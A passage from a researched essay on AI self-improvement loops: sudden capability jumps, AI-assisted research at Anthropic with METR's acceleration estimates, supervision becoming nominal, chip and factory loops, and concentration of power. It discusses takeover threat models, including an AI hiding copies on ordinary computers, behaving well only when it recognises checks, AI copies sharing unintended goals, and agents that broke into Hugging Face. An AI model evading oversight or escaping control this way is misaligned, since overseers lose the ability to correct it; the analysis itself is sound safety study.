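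The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates from a separate sample that perhaps 4 of 50 technologies would show a large, robust jump, and says even this is probably too high. Neither of the two AI trends AI Impacts examined, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. But the image-recognition trend covered only two years before the breakthrough, so it is weak evidence.

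The causes of the jumps may be more informative than their number. Aircraft in 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. They got faster every year but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, when the record speed for a crossing jumped about fourfold. An AI's abilities could likewise improve steadily for years without letting it act independently of people, until one last improvement made them all usable together. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that jumps happen when a technology can't work without all its parts, or when few people are working on it. Many people work on AI, so a jump there would probably have to come from adding a missing part, and nobody has shown that intelligence works that way.

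### Reasoning models

The biggest new idea in AI since 2024 has been training models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI previewed its first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025 and published the model and a description of the method. OpenAI's lead had lasted about four months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) linked the recent speed-up in algorithmic progress partly to reasoning models, so a single idea made a noticeable difference, but no laboratory pulled far ahead because of it.

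DeepSeek had already shown how much a follower could do with better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. These cases are evidence that one insight doesn't give a lasting lead, at least when rivals have similar models and can see from a public release that the idea works. They are weaker evidence about a method that one team keeps secret, or one so powerful that four months would be enough for an AI to take over.

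### The five tests

A sudden jump can pass all five tests. It crosses a threshold if the AI goes from harmless to able to take over in a few steps. Only one system crosses it at first if the team that makes the discovery has no close rival. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is public, but the first AI might already have acted by then.

Weaker AIs elsewhere might not be able to stop an AI that suddenly became much smarter. Byrnes borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as badly secured computers. Christiano hopes that aligned AIs will use these up before a dangerous one arrives. Byrnes replies that a much smarter AI would find opportunities its predecessors couldn't use.

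Failure would be especially hard to reverse if the AI needed little hardware, because it could hide copies on ordinary computers, and nobody could stop it by shutting down a few data centres. If it learned in a new way, its makers' years of experience with language models might be of little use in predicting its behaviour. Byrnes thinks people can prepare by studying the brain, but he warns that an AI that keeps learning could fail a test of its abilities one day and pass it later. People might have anywhere from two years' warning to almost none, and most might not recognise it as a warning.

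None of this requires an earlier intelligence explosion. In Byrnes's scenario the result would still be a FOOM in Yudkowsky's sense, since one project would rapidly get far ahead of the rest of the world. But the first-try problem can arise without a FOOM. Suppose a new training method takes one company's AI from slightly below the level at which it could take over to slightly above it. Even if progress were ordinary before and after the jump, and rivals caught up in six months, the company would still have to get that AI right the first time.

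## Human researchers with steadily better AI tools

In most AI research in 2026, researchers choose the problems and judge the results, and AI does more and more of the work in between. They use today's AI to build a better one, which becomes their next tool. This process doesn't depend on a sudden discovery or a laboratory that runs without people. People still have to read, decide and approve in every cycle, and faster software doesn't by itself make them faster.

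### Engelbart and UberTool

Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, described this cycle in his 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In a passage that Michael Nielsen (2015) quotes, Engelbart wrote that he wanted to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He imagined a way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with good notation and electronic aids. His method was "bootstrapping", in which his team built tools for its own use and then used them to build the next ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing in one demonstration. Thirty years later Engelbart was still making the case, in a talk that became Engelbart and Ruilifson's *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999).

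In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published, Hanson asked how far such a team could get. He described sets of tools that people use to improve one another. When the tools form a short loop and help one another a lot, they all improve quickly for a while, but no more than three of these "storms" in history have changed how fast the world economy grows. He then imagined a firm called UberTool that spends millions on a promising set of tools. It sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements secret, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

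Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He saw early that computers would be unusually good at helping people improve computers, he knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools, so a firm that works in secret misses most of them.

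Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but mainly because the gains from his tools fed back only weakly into further gains. The tools helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, and left the thinking to the same brains as before. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into fighting the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 percent would be only 2 percent. His team was also tiny compared with the rest of the computer industry. If a firm produces 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making its staff 50 percent more productive adds only half a percent to the total. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than in the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 percent gain would not lead to sustained improvement if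 it came once and did not help produce further gains.

Yudkowsky expected a different result if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do. Today's laboratories fall between Engelbart's case and that one. Their tools do some of the thinking, and a leading company probably produces far more than 1 percent of the progress it relies on, although it still buys its chips from others. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting Engelbart to fail are therefore weaker when applied to these laboratories.

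### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes where this kind of research could lead, in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler starts from research as organisations already practise it, with different people and programs gathering data, proposing designs, running tests and comparing results. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, speeding up research as it does. If AI ends up doing nearly all of them, AI technology is improving itself, but no single system ever has to rewrite its own code. A translation program, for example, only translates, and a separate development process made up of many AI services produces its next version.

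A service in Drexler's sense does a bounded task in a bounded time with bounded resources. The collection is comprehensive because it includes the service of developing new services. If no existing system can do a job, the development process builds one that can. Together, the services could be as capable as the single superintelligence in a FOOM, although none of them would need a plan for the world. Drexler accepted that people could also build powerful agents, AIs that act on their own to pursue goals. He argued that people could get most of what they want from advanced AI without building such agents, and could use the services to protect themselves from agents that others built.

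### Whether tools stay tools

The argument over whether AI could remain a tool is older than Drexler's model. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for overlooking the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky suggested that a far more advanced AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose and describe that action and its likely effects, and a person would decide whether to carry it out.

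Yudkowsky replied that people can trust Google Maps because they know what a good route is and can tell whether they got one. An AI far more intelligent than its users might choose from a vast range of plans that they could not evaluate, so they would have to rely on its own summary of what the chosen plan would do. Its makers would therefore have to ensure that it looked for plans that were good for people and described them honestly, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

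In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that companies that require a person to approve an AI's actions will tend to lose to those that don't, because waiting for approval slows the AI down. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because choosing what to do is part of learning and thinking well. An AI that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem should learn more from the same computing power than one that leaves those choices to a person.

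Drexler thought that an AI could make choices like these without becoming dangerous. Developers can reward a system for good results during training and still get one that does a single job rather than seeking rewards in the wider world. He also argued that oversight doesn't have to slow research much, since people can direct and monitor the work without approving every step.

Gwern has been right that the market would favor agents. AI companies now compete to sell coding agents, which edit files, run programs and try again when something fails. Most do a bounded job and then stop, much like Drexler's services. But a bounded job is only a limited safeguard, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed.

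### Spurts and narrow gains

If people still do part of the research, their part limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour project writing and running code, and the other 10 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 13 hours. Another tenfold improvement brings it down to 10.3 hours, and no improvement in coding can bring it below 10.

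This is a small example of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues predict. The spurt ends when only the researcher's own 10 hours of work remain, and another can begin when AI learns to do part of that work. They expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check. For example, engineers can quickly measure whether a change lets a model run on less computing power, but they may need an expensive experiment to learn whether a new network design is better.

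The loop could also speed up the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms without speeding up the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. Suppose the feedback has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency makes the next one worth 0.2 percent less to broad capabilities. The paper's condition for broad acceleration subtracts that 0.2 from the total, leaving 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Broad capabilities then grow more and more slowly even though the algorithms improve faster and faster.

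However, the gap between narrow and broad capabilities might not last. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### How much faster research has become

Surveys give the largest estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) also objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

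Even accurate surveys of people's productivity would not measure how fast AI is improving. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI gave its staff a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about a fivefold gain would be enough.

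METR then looked for the effect in the models themselves. Its staff examined Anthropic's data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If they are right, Anthropic's conversion was probably too pessimistic, because under that conversion its staff would have had to become about forty times as productive within months.

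The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

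Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that the company has already crossed it, and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Under the growth-spurt model, it may not compound. METR's best evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a spurt should appear first.

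Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from 1 percent. A natural reading of "led" is that people supervised this work only at a high level. A year earlier, most employees Anthropic surveyed thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The two figures measure different things, but by either measure, people led most of the research.

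### What happened to programmers' output

When AI speeds up one stage of a larger job, the next stage may not keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so it was an unusually favourable place to attempt the doubling.

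The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using developers whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with practice to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The gain was barely visible in the company's oldest code. It was also not clearly larger after the release of any of three stronger models, which suggests that better tools take time to raise output because people have to learn how to use them. That delay lengthens the generation time of any self-improvement loop that depends on people.

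Review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. Developers undid or repaired changes no more often than before, so there was no visible loss of quality.

Anthropic reported an even larger increase in code, about eightfold per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that a strict bottleneck elsewhere in the job would cap any such increase. For example, if coding once took half an engineer's time and the rest of the job could not speed up, output could at most double. Either AI is speeding up the rest of the job too, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. As an example of the second possibility, one reader said their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

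### When supervision becomes nominal

A person can leave most of the small decisions to an AI and still be in charge. Anthropic classified the decisions in people's sessions with Claude and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents proposed and tested ideas for a safety research problem over a total of 800 hours. The agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in a week. People had still chosen the problem and the measure of success.

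Supervision becomes nominal when the supervisor would approve the work whether or not it was sound. At the company He and colleagues studied, people increasingly approved changes without comment, which could mean that the changes were good or that nobody had looked closely. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* explains that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company now has Claude review code that Claude wrote.

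An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that reviewers can neglect to check work when they trust its source. The reviewers examined drafts from a source that made errors 30 percent of the time. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they were told the rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Reviewers who looked up the relevant line always corrected the error, so they lacked effort rather than ability. The instructions were given in a prompt, which suggests that the reviewers were AI models. If so, the result applies most directly to arrangements like Anthropic's, in which AI checks AI.

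The paper also gives a rule for when to stop reviewing. Reviewers divide three by the highest error rate they can accept, and stop once they have checked that many pieces of work without finding an error. Accepting one error in a hundred means about 300 clean checks, which is practical for ordinary bugs. If reviewers could not tolerate sabotage even once in a million tasks, they would need three million clean checks, and an AI that could recognise the checks might behave well only during them.

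Researchers can gradually hand over control to AI without ever deciding to. Each time the AI proves reliable, it makes sense to check its work a little less, and teams that do gain a competitive advantage. Laboratories could test their supervision by planting faults in AI-written work and counting how many the reviewers catch, since the number of approvals is a very poor measure of it.

### One model behind many tools

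AI can become dangerously capable even while people remain in charge. A model that could take over might spend months as a coding assistant, with an engineer approving every change. But with people in charge, the model doesn't automatically get more access as it gets more capable, because somebody has to grant it. People lose that protection once they supervise in name only, and they may not notice when that happens.

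In Drexler's account, no single system crosses the threshold, because different services do different jobs and can check one another. Laboratories have built less varied systems. At Anthropic, copies of Claude write the code, review it and lead a quarter of the research. If those copies shared a goal that their makers had not intended, Carlsmith would count them as a single agent, even if they appeared to be many separate tools. The laboratory would then have to get one AI right. Using unrelated models for writing and reviewing would help, although they might still fail in similar ways if they were trained on similar data.

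Most failures on this route are reversible. An engineer can undo a bad change or go back to last year's tool, as long as somebody still understands the code well enough to recognize that the change is bad. Lessons from one tool also apply to the next better than they would in a FOOM or a sudden jump, because each tool differs only a little from the one before and thousands of people use it for familiar work. But those lessons come mostly from bounded tasks under supervision, so they are less useful for predicting what the same model would do if it were running the research.

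People should get years of warning if human researchers set the pace of progress, but less if that pace has already doubled. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had markedly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report and considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after the models' date.

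## Loops through chips, factories and revenue

AI can also help improve itself through the hardware it runs on. Better AI could design faster chips and run the factories that make them, and AI already earns money that pays for more chips. These loops are slower than the software loop, and researchers have studied them less. But if the software loop stalls, AI progress could still accelerate through hardware.

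### Better chips, and more of them

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe two hardware loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Faster chips let developers train and run better AI, which then designs the next chips.

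In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport the materials, and build and run the chip factories. More factories make more chips, developers use the chips to train better AI, and that AI designs better robots.

The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for both loops, with the software loop for comparison. The last column shows how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

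| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a new model (months) | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Adapting factories (months) and making enough of the new chips (many months) | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Building new factories (years) | About 80% | About 5 |

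Some of this room is much harder to reach than the rest. Current chipmaking methods could deliver about two of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology. The other four would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computing. The figure for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output with solar panels in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

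Delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but a better printing machine helps only after ASML builds it and a chipmaker installs it.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Much of the expertise in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI, so AI developers have little of it to use as training data. Chip researchers also have to run experiments in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI quick feedback on its work. Production comes last because it needs capable robots.

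### Why slower loops improve the odds

The software loop keeps running after the hardware loops start, so their effects add up. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with chip technology as well, and 90 percent with all three loops.

A second loop can keep the first from stalling. In the research equation from earlier, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the exponent was 0.9 and the software loop stalled on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI also improves the chips, so that every 1 percent gain in software efficiency eventually brings 0.25 percent more computing power. This adds 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, to the exponent, which raises it to 1.025, so progress accelerates.

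Forethought has historical evidence that the return to chip research is high. Each doubling of the resources that went into hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, and progress will get harder as chips approach physical limits. However, the return could fall far below five and still be above 1.

The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return further. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

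Historical returns may be a poor guide if the number of researchers suddenly increases sharply. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, usually several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once. If tools like this improve too slowly, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. The argument applies to software too, but it is probably stronger for chips, where more of the testing has to happen in a factory.

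The odds also leave out obstacles that people might create, such as regulation or war. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerates would be about 82 percent. Forethought puts it at 75 percent, which implies that whatever weakens one loop is likely to weaken the other.

Adding hardware to the feedback loop makes acceleration more likely but less sudden, because an explosion that depends on better chips can't happen until those chips are in use. If developers can train a new model every three months but need a year to get a better chip into use, AI software goes through four generations for each generation of chips.

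Even a little automation in other sectors may make a difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes singular within six years. This result depends on loops in research and in the economy reinforcing one another. But Ord's objection to continuous growth equations is especially strong here, because hardware has the longest generation times.

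### An industrial explosion

Robots that can build chip factories could build other kinds of factory too. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for rapid, sustained growth in an industry that no longer needs human workers.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an industry could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses United States government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Assuming that AI and robots can do all the work and that there are no new inventions, Binder estimates that the whole system could make a copy of itself in about a year, or somewhat less than two years with construction delays.

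Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put far more of its output into growth. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output.

The first doubling would take longer, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in the next two. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. Factories might employ more people during the boom.

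Investors would have a strong reason to pay for all this. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot can do the job, and in 2025 Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Robots would probably get cheaper as companies made more of them, as solar panels have. The price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 200 since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, which works out to a price drop of roughly 27 percent with each doubling of capacity.

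Binder also considers what would happen if robots couldn't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is too optimistic if the remaining task takes years to learn, but it shows that a few tasks that robots can't do need not stop growth early.

Local politics could be a bigger obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them. Binder replies that builders would move to places that welcomed them, which would delay growth rather than prevent it.

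### Capability, revenue and computing power

The revenue loop is already running and doesn't require robots. A company releases a better model, earns more from it, spends the money on computing power and data, and trains an even better model.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition under which this loop could accelerate without any automated research. It depends on the product of two numbers. The first is the percentage by which income rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. The second is the percentage by which capability rises when developers use 1 percent more training compute and 1 percent more data. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody finds a better algorithm. For example, if 1 percent more compute and data makes AI 0.6 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises income by 2 percent, the product is 1.2 and the loop accelerates.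 If 1 percent more capability raises income by only 1.5 percent, the product is 0.9 and the loop slows down.

The condition assumes that spending on compute and data grows in proportion to income. It applies to a single company's revenue or a whole economy's output.

Researchers know most about the effect of compute on capability. Leaving data aside, suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 index points, the figure given earlier. For the loop to keep its pace, each 4.5-point gain would then have to double a company's income. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have had to raise income about twelvefold.

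AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, it would have risen less than sixfold in the 19 months or less between those two models, so a typical company probably doesn't meet the condition. Anthropic is an exception because its revenue has grown faster. Revenue can also rise for reasons other than better models, such as customers slowly adopting existing ones, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. Counting data would make the condition easier to meet, but hardly any estimates exist of how much the companies spend on it.

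Revenue may not be the right measure of income, since AI companies get most of their money from investors. If investors respond to a better model more strongly than customers do, the loop could run faster than sales alone would allow. But it could also stop if investors lost confidence.

AI capability seems to have had very little effect on the income of whole economies so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. An acceleration that depended on world output would need a much larger effect.

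### The chip shortage of 2026

A company can turn revenue into computing power only if somebody can make the chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their single-company version of the loop that the company can buy more chips without noticeably changing the price. This is reasonable for one small buyer, but in 2026 every large AI company wanted more chips from the same few suppliers.

In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped supply and that the company was expanding faster to avoid becoming a bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage continued into the autumn, both in TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes and in the packaging that joins several chips into one unit. Nvidia and Apple took most of the available capacity.

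More wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, would not be enough to end the shortage. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported in December that Broadcom, another chip designer, also faced limited supplies of optical components and circuit boards.

Spending on chips has grown much faster than chip factories can expand. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC's revenue was on course to grow 44 percent in 2026. Most of the growth in AI computing power therefore probably comes from better chips and from AI chips taking a larger share of production. That share can't rise above 100 percent, so growth will eventually depend more on new factories, which take years to build.

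The shortage supports Forethought's view that chip production has the longest delays. It also weakens the money loop, because some of the extra revenue pushes up prices instead of buying more chips. But it makes the chip technology loop more valuable, because a better design is one of the few ways to get more computing power out of factories that are already full.

Even with enough factories, the money loop could run into other limits within a decade. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they ran short of electrical power or met other constraints.

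### A slow start and a fast finish

Forethought describes two scenarios in which much of the progress has to wait for hardware. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are not enough to accelerate progress. AI at first improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, while companies build factories and robots. Progress then accelerates, eventually becoming extremely fast.

The bumpy scenario begins with a software explosion that multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then fades. Forethought estimates that this is roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The hardware loops then start slowly and later become extremely fast. During the lull, people might reasonably conclude that the intelligence explosion was over.

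A slow start is weak evidence that the process will stay slow. The three loops together have room to increase effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or about 76 doublings. Recent doublings have taken about three months. If each new doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the first 38 take a little over four years and the other 38 take about seven months, with the last doubling taking two days.

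These numbers are only an illustration, but two days isn't far from what Forethought considers possible. It suggests that effective compute might double every day or so at the fastest, an estimate based partly on fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. Hardware also gives progress more room to accelerate before it reaches a physical limit, so an explosion that starts slowly could end up faster than one that relies on software alone.

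A minimum doubling time would make the ending much slower. If no doubling could take less than a month, the last 38 in the example would take just over three years instead of seven months. Factories might impose such a minimum for a while, but better technology could shorten it. The slow start is not guaranteed either. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* warns that a large jump in software could shorten the minimum much earlier, by suddenly automating other work and reducing the time needed to make chips.

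### Who would hold power

Whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. Forethought thinks the explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and that a single company might pull far ahead. If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence, because the leader would depend on them. If progress required many more factories, countries with mines, builders and power plants would gain influence too. China and the Gulf states would then be more likely to play a large part, since they can expand industry quickly.

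Buyers can have few suppliers to choose from at each step even when the supply chain is spread over many countries. In October 2026, Chen's industry sources noticed that TSMC was becoming more explicit about the bargaining power it gets from its lead in chipmaking. Such a supplier can restrain every AI company at once, but whoever controlled it would also have enormous power. Forethought recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

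Power might also become more concentrated as growth continued. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and military power still depends heavily on production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

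Citizens could lose power within their own countries too. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives governments a reason to listen to them. Binder compares a government with automated industry to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its population. Citizens could lose power in this way even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

### Factories that no longer need people

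Robot factories would add a physical threshold to the intelligence threshold. An AI that overpowered people today would still need them to run power plants, mine materials and replace broken chips. Once robots could do all of this, an AI could get rid of people without losing its supplies. People would build robot factories for profit, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario has to deceive somebody to get its machinery.

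Several AIs might cross this threshold together, since different companies would run the mines, power plants and factories and might use different models. But the companies might all buy the same leading model to control their robots. If its copies shared a goal, people would again have to get that one model right.

Failures would be much easier to reverse while people still make the chips and run the power plants, because they can refuse to supply an AI that misbehaves. That safeguard disappears once the industry has no human workers, even if the AI that runs it is no more intelligent than before.

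How well earlier lessons carry over depends on when people learn them. During the slow years, each AI would differ only moderately from the last, and engineers could watch it at work in thousands of factories. In the example with 76 doublings of effective compute, however, half of the doublings come in the last seven months, so an AI at the end could be very different from anything people had studied.

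This route would probably give years of public warning. Nobody can hide thousands of mines, factories and power stations, and regulators would also detect the growth through rules based on large chip purchases. Acting on the warning would be harder. Binder expects any country that refused the robots to fall quickly behind those that accepted them. Governments would have the most time to agree on limits in the early years, when growth still looked ordinary and limits were hardest to justify.

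## Cycles spread across many firms and many AI agents

A loop through factories needs hundreds of companies, and a software loop could also spread well beyond one laboratory. People who call such a cycle "distributed" can mean different things. Several competing companies may build AI and learn from one another, many AI agents may together do what none could do alone, or copies of a single model may work throughout the economy and pool what they learn. A cycle can be spread out in one of these ways and concentrated in another. For example, a company with no serious rival might run ten million agents.

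### Hanson's case against a local explosion

Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky was about whether one AI project could outpace all the others. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster. But he can't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve so much faster than everyone else combined, when they are also trying as hard as they can.

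Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised parts, or modules. He thinks a project would have to improve thousands of modules to become much better at inventing things of every kind, which is far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could manage. He also doesn't expect a clever overall design to get around the problem. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable design do hugely better than another.

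A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for its next project and lets other teams build on its work. A team that keeps its improvements to itself gives up that money. When better AI speeds up AI research, each project's share of the research stays the same if all projects benefit equally. If a project does 5 percent of the world's AI research and a new tool triples everyone's output, the project still does 5 percent. It pulls ahead only if the feedback from better AI to faster research is much stronger inside the project than outside.

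Hanson expects superintelligence to be like industry, which took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might mistakenly picture a single blacksmith forging it by himself.

In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky replied that companies don't trade research in this way. He said they either publish it or keep it secret, and he knew of no group of leading firms that shared all their discoveries only with one another. Hanson answered that secrets leak anyway. He said a software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its ideas to competitors, because it gains from its competitors' leaks in return.

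Insights don't have to leak equally from every project, though. Yudkowsky joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. A project that managed this would have the rest of the world's improvements as well as its own.

Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would depend on the rest of the economy for long. He imagined aliens watching the first humans and concluding that intelligence was useless, because a brain can't control the ribosomes that make the body's proteins. Humans couldn't grow new limbs or spit venom by thinking about it, but they built factories.

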